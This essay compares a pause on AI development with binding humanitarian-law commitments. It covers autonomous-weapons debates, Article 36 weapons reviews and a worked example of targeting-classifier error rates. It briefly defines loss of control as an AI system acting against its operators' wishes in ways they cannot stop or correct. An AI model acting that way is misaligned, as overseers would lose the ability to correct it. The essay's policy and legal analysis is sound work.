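# Binding humanitarian-law commitments as an alternative to a pause on AI development

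## What do a pause on AI and humanitarian law each mean?

A pause on AI development, or moratorium, is a halt to building AI systems above some level, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, consists of the treaties and customary rules that limit how states and armed groups fight. Some people want AI development to stop until developers can make it safe. Others reply that nobody could enforce such a halt, and that states should instead accept the laws of war as a binding constraint on whatever they do with AI. The disagreement now covers AI in general, but it began as a debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

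### What a pause would stop

A pause on AI can mean a halt to training, deployment or research. Training is the long computation that turns data into a working system, and deployment is selling a model or putting it to use. Research is the search for better methods, much of it in experiments too small to yield a product. A halt to training leaves existing models on the market, while a halt to deployment lets a company build a stronger model and keep it for its own use. A halt to research would be the broadest, covering universities as well as companies. Proposals also differ in whom they cover and what would end the pause.

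The best-known proposal for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

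The restriction covered training but not research or the sale of existing models, so it was narrower than the letter's reputation suggests. The signatories wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and they wanted research to focus on making current systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories listed several precedents: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities.

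The signatories did not specify how to measure how "powerful" a system is. Later proposals mostly do this with a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The signatories also set a minimum term for the pause but no clear test for ending it, beyond a general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The letter has collected 31,810 signatures, but the labs did not pause. Models stronger than GPT-4 have been on sale for years, so a halt at that threshold would now mean returning to weaker models.

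The Future of Life Institute's later Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, the usual name for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The statement has 134,015 signatures. The prohibition would have no fixed term. It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Such a halt could last a year or forever, and its length would depend largely on who decides whether the conditions are met. The statement does not name anyone to make that decision.

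### What humanitarian law consists of

The laws of war are much older, and they are meant for a war that is already going on. *What is International Humanitarian Law?*, a legal factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have entrusted with spreading knowledge of this law, says its purpose is to limit the effects of armed conflict. The law does this by protecting people who are not or no longer fighting and by restricting the weapons and tactics of those who are. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether a state may go to war at all, and it permits force only in self-defence or with the authorisation of the Security Council. Humanitarian law applies equally to the aggressor and the victim.

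The core of humanitarian law is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The first protects wounded and sick soldiers on land, the second protects wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea, the third protects prisoners of war, and the fourth protects civilians. Every state is a party to them, 196 in all. No other treaties are more widely ratified, according to the Cleveland Experts Meetings' *White Paper on The Need to Strengthen International Humanitarian Law*, which thirty specialists prepared after a series of discussions in 2024.

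Three Additional Protocols supplement the Conventions. Protocol I (1977) protects victims of international conflicts, Protocol II (1977) protects victims of conflicts within a state, and Protocol III (2005) added a new protective emblem, the red crystal. All states are parties to the Conventions, but not all are parties to the Protocols. Separate treaties cover particular weapons, including biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993), anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

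Customary law fills many of the gaps in treaty law. A customary rule arises from "a general practice accepted as law", the standard formula used in the ICRC factsheet. In principle it binds all states, including those that never ratified a treaty containing the same rule, and it also binds armed groups in civil wars. A 2005 ICRC study found that more customary rules than treaty rules apply to civil wars.

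### When the law applies

Most of these rules apply only in an armed conflict, a term the 1949 drafters deliberately left undefined. Earlier law had relied on declarations of war, so a government could avoid its duties by describing an attack as a police action. Whether an armed conflict exists now depends on the facts. The ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) gives the accepted tests, which international courts have largely worked out since the 1990s.

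The threshold for an armed conflict between states is very low. Any resort to armed force is enough, including a minor skirmish or an attack the other side never responds to. Accidents, weapons sales to one of the parties, and acts of private persons not acting for a state do not meet the threshold.

The threshold is higher for conflicts inside a state. The non-state side must be organised, and the violence must be sufficiently intense. Courts judge organisation by factors such as a command structure, control of territory and the ability to plan operations. They judge intensity by the weapons used, the number of casualties and how many civilians have fled. Riots and isolated acts of violence do not meet this threshold. No central authority classifies conflicts. The parties classify their own situation, and the ICRC makes an independent assessment for its own work.

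This threshold matters for AI because the dangers in the 2023 letter included machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation, none of which requires an armed conflict. A company that trains a dangerous model in peacetime is not a party to a conflict. Experts generally agree that a cyber operation by one state starts an armed conflict if it does the sort of physical damage to another state that a bomb would do, but the law is unsettled on operations that only disable or disrupt digital infrastructure.

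### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Once a conflict exists, three principles govern attacks.

Distinction is the rule that parties to a conflict may aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An army may shell an enemy barracks, for example, but not the block of flats across the road. The rule also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker does not distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

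Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target is likely to harm civilians. The expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Suppose an air force wants to destroy an electricity substation that supplies both an enemy radar and a hospital. The planners must weigh the advantage of disabling the radar against the patients who may die when the power fails, since the ICRC reads the rule as covering reasonably foreseeable indirect harm. If that harm would be excessive, they must call off the strike. The rule includes no number or formula for "excessive", so a person has to judge it, which is one reason delegating the decision to software is contentious.

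Precautions are the feasible steps a party must take to verify its targets and reduce civilian harm. A unit that believes a warehouse holds ammunition has to check. If civilian staff go home at six and the attack can wait until seven, it should wait. Defenders have duties too, such as keeping military sites away from densely populated areas where they can. "Feasible" means possible in practice, given both humanitarian and military considerations, so what a party must do varies with the circumstances.

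### Existing law, a new treaty and a political declaration

When somebody proposes that states "commit to humanitarian law" on AI, the phrase can mean three different things, and they differ in legal force.

Existing humanitarian law already binds the military use of AI. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that this law covers all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future". According to Antonio Coco, a lawyer at the University of Essex, in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), the prevailing consensus among states is that the law is technologically neutral, so distinction, proportionality and precautions apply in full whether a soldier or an AI-enabled system carries out the act. A decision-support system, for example, is software that proposes or ranks targets or plans for a person to approve.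 A soldier who approves a strike on its advice is under the same rules as one who worked from a paper map. The duties fall on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on the machine.

A new treaty would add duties only for the states that joined it. The ICRC has wanted one on autonomous weapons since 2021. Coco explains that its proposals include banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and the use of autonomous weapons against people, and regulating the rest. The Cleveland experts endorsed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. No such treaty exists, though governments have discussed the subject for years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the members'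 November 2026 review conference. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

A political declaration creates no legal duty. In February 2023, the United States launched one on military AI, a set of expressly non-legally binding guidelines that 32 states had endorsed by 1 November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Governments issue similar texts about AI outside war. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the participating governments reaffirmed a common responsibility for building safe and secure advanced AI.

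The newest declaration combines existing binding law with a political promise about AI. A conference in Jordan adopted the Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War on 7 December 2026 on behalf of 133 states. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), those states affirmed that military uses of AI must remain under human control and said the main problem was implementation rather than a lack of legal protection. China and France were among the six states that launched the initiative with the ICRC. Reuters' *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026) reports that Israel and Myanmar did not sign. Much of the text reaffirms the Geneva Conventions, which bind all 133 states as well as Israel and Myanmar. The pledge on human control of AI is a political promise, so a government that broke it would be acting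 unlawfully only if its conduct also violated a treaty or a customary rule.

A binding commitment means either existing law or a new treaty. The choice matters for the comparison with a pause, because almost every state has accepted existing law, but it has no rules written for AI. A new treaty could contain such rules, but each state would have to agree to join it.

### Limits on building and limits on fighting

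The two approaches differ mainly in what they restrict. A pause limits what anyone may build, whatever they intend to do with it, while humanitarian law mainly limits what the parties to an armed conflict may do.

If a company in a country at peace trained a model for office work that was far above the permitted level, a pause on training would forbid it, but humanitarian law's rules on attacks would not apply. If an army at war picked its targets with a small model several years old, humanitarian law would govern every strike. A pause on new training would let the army keep using that model, which falls below any threshold that pause advocates have in mind.

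A pause would apply first to AI companies, whereas humanitarian law more often protects a technology company from attack than regulates it. The company's staff and property ordinarily count as civilian, as the Cleveland experts observed, though staff can lose that protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, and property can lose it by becoming a military objective.

Although humanitarian law mainly governs armed conflict, some of it also applies in peacetime and to weapons development. States that join the biological and chemical weapons conventions agree not to develop, produce or use those weapons. The ICRC points out that nearly all weapons treaties contain some duties that apply at all times, such as the bans on stockpiling cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check the legality of new weapons while still studying or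 developing them, a process known as a weapons review. Humanitarian law can therefore prohibit building something, but it has done so for particular kinds of weapon, and a general-purpose AI model is not a weapon in itself, even if an army can make it part of one.

A government could support both approaches without contradiction. They become alternatives when advocates argue that only one is achievable, or that work on one takes effort away from the other. Judging that argument requires comparing the approaches on three criteria: harms prevented, enforceability and political feasibility. The first is which dangers, from an unlawful airstrike to a loss of control, each approach would avert if everyone complied. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Enforceability is whether the other parties would find out about a violation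 and could do anything about it. Political feasibility is whether governments would agree to the approach, especially those of the countries that build the most capable AI and have the strongest armed forces.

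## Who has argued for humanitarian law in place of a halt, and on what grounds?

The case for humanitarian law in place of a halt began as an argument about weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, an American campaigning organisation, published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Of two later texts on the subject, both dated 9 April 2013, one called for a pause and the other rejected a ban in favour of the laws of war.

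The call for a pause came from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN Human Rights Council as an independent expert on unlawful killings. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asked every state to adopt a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for autonomous weapons. The moratorium would last until states had agreed on an international framework. He argued that people know little about a weapon's risks before it exists, and that once it exists, its availability and the interests behind it may prevent effective control.

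Heyns's list leaves out research and development, though the words "at least" left states free to add them. He probably left them out on purpose, because elsewhere in the report he includes both among the activities that arms-control treaties restrict, and he describes the importance of free scientific study as a powerful reason not to regulate them.

The case against a ban came from two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They were answering Human Rights Watch and like-minded campaigners, not Heyns, so their target was a permanent ban that included development. Their argument rests on four premises:

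1. Autonomy arrives by degrees, so states will not be able to agree on what a ban covers.
2. A ban binds only the scrupulous, because the states most likely to misuse these weapons would stay out or cheat.
3. A halt forgoes more precise weapons, which might spare civilians.
4. Existing law can adapt to autonomous weapons.

Instead of a ban, Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to apply humanitarian law to its own weapons, explain its standards publicly, share test results with allies and let common expectations grow, "whether formally binding or not". They did not want a new treaty, because they thought a hasty binding protocol would be either too vague to matter or soon out of date. The original argument for law over a ban therefore combined existing binding rules with new informal ones. Anyone who uses it to support a new binding commitment on AI is taking it further than they did.

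They held to this position as the campaign grew. In October 2013, when a coalition of computer scientists joined the call for a ban, Anderson and Waxman (2013) called a pre-emptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) conceded that these weapons' special features make existing law harder to apply, but concluded that states could adapt the law and that outright prohibition was misguided. Daniel Reisner, the new co-author, had headed the Israeli military's international law department.

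### Autonomy arrives by degrees

Anderson and Waxman describe how a small armed robot that scouts for infantry could become autonomous one step at a time. At first the robot looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. A later version fires on its own but needs the operator's permission when it estimates that civilian harm would exceed a set level. If the enemy can jam the radio link to the operator, the designers may remove the link. No single step clearly turns the robot into an autonomous weapon, so Anderson and Waxman expected that states would never agree on which systems a treaty prohibits.

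Heyns accepted that robotic development is incremental, that bright lines are hard to find, and that the same platform can defuse a bomb or carry a weapon. He also pointed out that human supervision may be nominal, because a supervisor cannot override a machine that decides in nanoseconds using information the supervisor cannot see. But he drew the opposite conclusion, that states have a reason to stop and take stock early if the technology can creep almost unnoticed into a situation that endangers international security.

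The premise also gives Anderson and Waxman's argument less support than it needs. In November 2012, a US Department of Defense policy directive defined autonomous weapons and set approval procedures for developing and fielding them. Anderson and Waxman adopt that definition and praise parts of the directive. If officials can work with the definition, treaty negotiators might be able to as well, although a single ministry can settle its own borderline cases, while rival states would each interpret them to suit themselves. Humanitarian law is also vague in places, as Anderson and Waxman concede about proportionality, yet they are content to rely on it.

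### A ban binds only the scrupulous

Anderson and Waxman predicted that limits on autonomous weapons would win wide but superficial support and have "little traction among those most likely to develop and use them". They argued that a machine that shoots at whoever is shooting, with no ability to detect civilians, is much easier to build than one that can comply with the law. Somebody would build and sell the crude version, they argued, and careful states would then need fast automated defences against it. They also noted that early prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft had eroded, while the ban on poison gas had largely held.

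A government willing to break a ban may be equally willing to break the rules on distinction and proportionality. Anderson and Waxman themselves list parties that flagrantly disregard those principles among the gravest dangers of autonomous weapons. Their premise that some governments would not comply is therefore an objection to both approaches, unless reluctant governments are more likely to respect humanitarian law than a ban.

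There are some grounds for preferring humanitarian law to a ban on autonomy. The rule of distinction already binds every state, so nobody has to persuade a reluctant government to join, and armed forces have lawyers and procedures for applying it. A ban would also be hard to check by looking at equipment. Heyns gives the example of Samsung's guard robots in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, which humans operated but which also had an "automatic mode". An inspector could not tell from the hardware which mode an army would use in a war.

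Compliance is no easier to check under existing law, however. Article 36 requires each state to review its own weapons, which Heyns called "internal introspection, not external inspection". The review depends on the state's good faith, and the state need not disclose the results. In 2013 neither a ban nor existing law offered a reliable way to catch a government that chose to cheat.

### A halt forgoes more precise weapons

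The humanitarian argument against a halt is that some autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Fear, panic and the desire for revenge lead soldiers to fire when they should not, and a machine has none of these. It also does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire for longer. Anderson and Waxman add that machines might misidentify fewer targets and use less force. They expected responsible states to begin with rigid rules, such as barring a system from firing without human approval if it detects anyone within a set distance of the target. A treaty that prohibited even research would prevent people from learning what benefits they had given up.

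Anderson and colleagues cited the 2011 war in Libya as an example of the benefits of speed. NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow and unable to stay overhead long enough to hit moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. Commanders asked the United States for surveillance drones and then for armed ones. A shorter gap between identifying a target and striking it leaves less time for civilians to enter the area. But people piloted those drones remotely, so the example supports faster targeting rather than machines that choose targets themselves.

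Heyns granted much of this. He wrote that robots do not rape, do not torture unless programmed to, and can leave a digital record of what they did. A soldier facing an unknown person may shoot out of an instinct for survival, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. He also noted the argument that if machines came to obey humanitarian law better than people do, armies might have a duty to use them.

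He nevertheless doubted that fewer deaths in each conflict would mean fewer deaths overall, because a government that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily. To take an invented example, if machines halved the deaths in an average war but states fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Anderson and Waxman replied that it is wrong to withhold protection from soldiers and civilians to pressure politicians, because this in effect holds those soldiers and civilians hostage. They also argued that diplomacy, politics and the nature of the threat have far more influence on how often states fight. Neither side had data on how autonomous weapons affect decisions to go to war.

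Part of the dispute is moral, and even perfect data would not settle it. Heyns asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even among enemy soldiers. If it is, he thought, no gain in accuracy could justify it. He also worried about holding machines to the legal minimum set for people, since soldiers sometimes show mercy that no rule demands. Anderson and Waxman think how reliably the attacker behaves matters more than whether it is a human or a machine.

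Scholars still disagree about whether combat with machines will be more humane than combat with human soldiers. Heller maintains that it eventually will be in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He quotes a critic, Bo, who doubts the claim of superior accuracy, given current accuracy rates and how armies use AI to find targets in present wars. Klonowska and Woodcock question how useful it is for lawyers to ask whether humans or machines perform better, in a paper that the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* introduces.

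Evidence from Gaza suggests that speed can also endanger civilians. In Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey discuss Lavender and Gospel, two decision-support systems that Israel has used there. They argue that the systems produce vast amounts of targeting data, and that the resulting speed and scale make it harder to comply with the law in practice. Even if software made each strike somewhat more accurate, an army that attacked many more targets could still kill more civilians. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, so this evidence does not show what a fully autonomous weapon would do.

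How much a halt gives up also depends on its terms. Human Rights Watch's ban would have given up the benefits permanently. Heyns's moratorium did not name research, so engineers could have kept working on precision, and the benefits would only have been delayed. That delay could have been long, since states still have no agreed framework for autonomous weapons. A moratorium that began in 2013 on his terms would now be in its fourteenth year.

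### Existing law can adapt

Anderson and Waxman base this premise on the way humanitarian law treats any new weapon. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific target, or if it by nature causes unnecessary suffering. Autonomy does not automatically make a weapon fail either test. Whether each use is lawful then depends on the targeting rules and the setting. A system that cannot tell civilians from fighters would be unlawful in street fighting but might be lawful against submarines, where there are few or no civilians. Legal review can also block a weapon, as when Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. Anderson and Waxman concluded that existing norms are "sufficiently robust" for autonomous weapons.

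Later work partly supports them. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West is convinced by the existing literature that armies can follow humanitarian law with AI at least as well as with other modern technology. West's conclusion does not address whether they will comply.

Proportionality is the hardest rule for a machine to apply. Heyns observed that lawyers interpret it through ideas such as common sense, good faith and the judgement of a reasonable commander, and he doubted that programmers could translate these into code. Anderson and Waxman agreed that engineers were a long way from doing so in places crowded with civilians. They proposed fielding only systems with narrower tasks until the engineering improved. But only humanitarian law obliges a less careful army to wait, and machines' ability to apply that law is in doubt.

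Assigning responsibility is another weak point. If a machine kills unlawfully, a court might hold the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander responsible. Under the existing rules, a commander answers for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it and did nothing. Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand the programming well enough for that test to work. He argued that using a weapon should be unlawful if nobody can be held responsible for what it does. He also suggested assigning responsibility before deployment and reviewing recordings of every lethal use. Anderson and Waxman put less weight on criminal trials because they think the law protects people most when it binds a whole side through its planning and rules of engagement.

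Some recent critics think the law itself has to change. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025), Martin complains that scholars have focused on whether autonomous weapons can comply with existing rules and whether treaties should restrict them, while neglecting how the rules might need adapting. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI-powered weapons bring new risks and that regulators need technical knowledge to address them. Assaad and Dorsey add that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, because the trouble lies less in their design than in how the army uses them, which a review of the weapon alone would miss.

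In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell treats the law itself as a reason for a ban. She contrasts people who would reinterpret legal norms whenever they obstruct new weapons with people who believe security depends on respect for legal principles rooted in morality. Someone who takes her view has no reason to choose between humanitarian law and a ban, since the ban follows from the law's own principles.

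### The objection that this is a false choice

Heyns also asked for both a halt and legal commitments. Immediately after asking states for a moratorium, he asked them to declare, individually and in international bodies, a commitment to obey humanitarian law and human rights law in all activities involving robotic weapons. He also asked them to back the declaration with rigorous checks at every stage of development. States already had these legal duties, but the checks would have been new for any state without them.

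The requested moratorium would have kept the weapons out of use while governments decided what to do about them. The requested legal commitment would have governed the research that continued in the meantime and any weapons that states later permitted. Heyns wanted the moratorium first because some steps would be difficult to reverse.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban, also asked for both. In May 2013, its *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics* urged all countries to carry out the two recommendations. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) similarly asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and to ensure that their other AI systems do not contribute to violations of international law. More than 200 organisations and individuals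 joined the appeal, according to Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*.

A state can temporarily restrict a weapon and apply the laws of war to it in the same document, as the Pentagon did in its 2012 directive. Anderson and Waxman treated the directive as a model of responsible practice under existing law. Heyns welcomed it as "a form of moratorium" because it barred the development and fielding of certain weapons unless they went through special procedures.

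Some participants still have to choose between humanitarian law and a halt, for reasons of bargaining and priorities rather than principle. A government that rejects any halt might still accept stronger legal duties, and diplomats would then have to decide whether to take that offer or hold out for more. Anderson and Waxman also feared that a campaign for an unrealistic ban would shape international expectations before more workable standards had developed.

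### From weapons to AI in general

Lawyers have since argued that existing law is also enough for AI outside weapons. Just Security's essay *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty: International Law as a Starting Point* covers all kinds of AI, including chatbots. It argues that international law is technology-neutral and already applies to what states do with AI, so a new treaty is "not a given". It adds that treaties take years, technology can overtake them, and negotiators seeking consensus may weaken existing standards.

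This resembles Anderson and Waxman's warning about hasty protocols, but the essay draws on a much broader body of law. Besides humanitarian law, it relies on human rights law, the rule against interfering in other states' affairs, and duties to take reasonable care to prevent harm. It concedes that enforcement is "notoriously scarce". It does not mention a pause, so it is not an argument for law in place of one. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* takes the same broad approach to AI agents, which are systems that can pursue goals and act without continuous human oversight.

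The clearest recent defence of existing humanitarian law, Dear and Pacholska's *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI* (2026), makes the more limited argument that military uses of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, need no new rules. Dear and Pacholska argue that humans remain accountable when they delegate lethal force to machines, and that existing law already regulates that decision. They consider international discussions of autonomous weapons and decision-support systems unnecessary.

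Dear and Pacholska do not extend their confidence in humanitarian law to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. This is the kind of AI that most worries supporters of a pause. Dear and Pacholska say the real concern with it is the law on whether a state may go to war at all, and that the UN should concentrate on that.

Interest in international law rose again in September 2026, when Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton published *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*. Just Security introduced the essay by saying that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such efforts could include limits on development as easily as rules for war.

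None of these works proposes humanitarian law as a substitute for a general pause on AI, though others may. The closest is Modern Diplomacy's *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT* (2025), which opposes limits on computing power and favours existing laws, but it means domestic laws against discrimination, fraud and copyright theft. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese model it presents as a compact rival to larger models, as proof that limits on hardware are futile. It also defines the precautionary principle as acting only when risks are very likely. This nearly reverses the usual meaning, which is that serious risks can justify action before the evidence is conclusive.

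Most proposals for binding international law on AI in general would create new agreements. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* sets out a treaty on shared principles, with separate protocols for urgent problems such as global security risks. In September 2025 more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts asked for an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Either agreement could exist alongside a pause, and a red line could prohibit some kinds of development.

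### Which premises carry over

A pause on general AI also requires drawing a line, though the difficulty is smaller. General AI improves by degrees, and nobody can identify the exact model at which the danger begins. But supporters of a pause can set a limit on training compute, which is easier to measure than autonomy. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and developers are learning to build more capable models with less of it. This is the stronger part of Modern Diplomacy's point about DeepSeek. A fixed limit would let through more capable models over time, so regulators would need to be able to revise it.

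The worry about unscrupulous states also applies to general AI, but there it is a weaker argument for humanitarian law. In the weapons debate, both approaches restrained the same armies' use of the same machines. With general AI, a government that did not trust a rival to pause would gain little from the rival's promise to obey the laws of war, because the rival could keep that promise and still train more powerful models. General AI may also involve fewer players. Anderson and Waxman feared crude weapons that many states could build or buy, whereas Just Security's essay describes AI as concentrated in the hands of a few.

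When applied to a pause on AI development, the argument about lost benefits mostly concerns benefits outside war. A pause on the most powerful general models would not affect most targeting software, so it would sacrifice little of the precision that Anderson and Waxman hoped for. The main loss would be delayed progress on problems such as disease and climate change. That loss may be large, and it counts against a pause, but humanitarian law does not help anyone weigh it. For weapons, the law at least supplies a standard, which is whether the machine protects civilians as well as a soldier would.

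The weakest premise is that existing law can adapt. The principles of distinction and proportionality apply to attacks, and training a general model in peacetime doesn't involve an attack. International law as a whole covers more, but it mainly addresses states, while private companies build most of the leading models. SCL's *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes companies that label data in one country, test in another and sell in many more, and argues that international law is poorly equipped to deal with their economic power.

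## What would a binding humanitarian-law commitment on AI require?

When an army uses AI in an attack, existing law already places heavy duties on the people involved. A new commitment would have to add to those duties. An invented example helps show what the existing duties are.

### Software that proposes targets

Suppose an army is fighting over a town of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants. The army has a decision-support system that analyses phone records and drone footage to flag suspected combatants. The system flags 99% of the combatants and 5% of the civilians.

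| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,940 | 94,060 | 100,000 |

The software classifies 95% of the people in the town correctly, but only 990 of the 5,940 people it flags are combatants, or one in six. Civilians outnumber combatants 99 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces far more flags than near-perfect detection of combatants.

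Under the rule of distinction, the army cannot attack a person solely because they were flagged. Additional Protocol I requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, and there is a great deal of doubt when five flags in six are wrong. The law makes some allowance for honest and reasonable mistakes, but a commander who knew this error rate could hardly call such an attack reasonable. The army also could not weigh the harm to the 4,950 civilians under the rule of proportionality, because that rule covers incidental harm to civilians near a lawful target, and these civilians would be the targets themselves.

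Protocol I's rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" the target. These officers cannot pass that duty to the software or its manufacturer.

Suppose the officers put every flagged person through a second check that has the same error rates but uses different evidence. About 980 combatants and 248 civilians would remain, so about four in five of the remaining flags would be right. After a third such check, about 99% would be right. This works only if the checks' errors are independent. A shopkeeper who sells phones to fighters may look suspicious to the software because of his call records, and he will look just as suspicious to an analyst who reads the same records.

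Checking also takes time. The 5,940 flags would take 1,980 hours to check at twenty minutes each and 33 hours at twenty seconds each, and staff under pressure will be tempted to choose the faster check. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan warns that when software shortens decisions to seconds, commanders tend to trust the software without weighing the consequences. A unit under fire can check less than a headquarters can, but lack of time would be a weak excuse for an army that chose to generate thousands of flags.

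To meet these duties, a commander has to know how often the flags are wrong in this particular town, which a test score does not show. If most civilians had fled and only 1,000 remained alongside the 1,000 combatants, the same software would produce 990 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so 95% would be right. The commander therefore needs the error rates, some idea of the data behind them, and an estimate of who is in the area. What the software cannot detect also matters, because a combatant who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, even if the software has identified him correctly.

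Proportionality still applies after a target is confirmed. A combatant asleep in a crowded block of flats may be a lawful target, but bombing the building could still be unlawful. Khachatryan argues that armies need a clear record of what information the system used, which options they rejected, and how they weighed military advantage against civilian harm. Without that record, nobody could later tell whether an officer made that judgement or just approved the system's recommendation.

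### A weapon that acts on its own flags

Now suppose the army installs the classifier in a drone that attacks everyone it flags. Nobody checks individual targets after launch, so the people who plan and order the launch have to do the verifying beforehand. They must choose a place and time in which the drone will identify targets reliably enough, and understand the drone well enough to predict what it will do there.

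The drone would attack five civilians for every combatant over the full town. That would be an indiscriminate attack, but it does not necessarily make the drone an unlawful weapon everywhere. The drone might be lawful over a remote base with no civilians, provided it could spare surrendering or wounded soldiers.

An AI weapon would be unlawful everywhere only if it were indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could aim it or limit its effects as the law requires. A classifier that flagged civilians as often as combatants would fail this test because the operator could not use it to aim. A drone that kept learning after launch might also fail if its behaviour became impossible to predict.

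A May 2025 draft text by government experts, which Coco describes in the Lieber Institute essay, would ban autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects operators cannot anticipate or control well enough to comply with humanitarian law. It would subject other autonomous weapons to rules on human control, legal review and safeguards against bias. Only the ban on uncontrollable effects goes noticeably beyond restating the general tests, and even there the standard for control is compliance with existing law.

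### The weapons review

Humanitarian law applies to the development of AI mainly through the review required by Article 36. The state must determine whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Because the article covers acquisition as well as development, an army that buys a commercial model and builds it into a weapon must review the result.

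It is less clear whether the article also covers decision-support systems. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, points out in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) that "method of warfare" is ambiguous enough to raise doubts about technology that is not itself a weapon. There is a good case for including these systems, because a reviewer in the invented town who examined only the missiles would miss the software that suggests whom to fire them at.

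Lubin counts 174 parties to the Protocol, but they do not include the United States, India, Iran or Israel. A customary rule would bind those four as well, but whether one exists is disputed, and Lubin cites a 2018 study that concluded it does not. Some states outside the Protocol conduct similar reviews anyway. Only a handful of the parties have publicly acknowledged conducting any, and there are no generally accepted standards for conducting them.

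AI also makes the review harder because the system keeps changing. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier so that it catches 99.5% of combatants but wrongly flags 7% of civilians. The developer could truthfully advertise better detection. But in the full town, the new version would flag 995 combatants and 6,930 civilians, so only about one flag in eight would be right. A review of the old version would no longer describe the system in use.

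Some military models do not change between versions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the American AI company Anthropic and the US government, describes Anthropic's model Claude as static once deployed. To change it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, and the Department of Defense and outside cloud providers test each new model before the department approves it for use. These tests cover security and performance, not legal compliance, but they show that a military can review each new model before using it.

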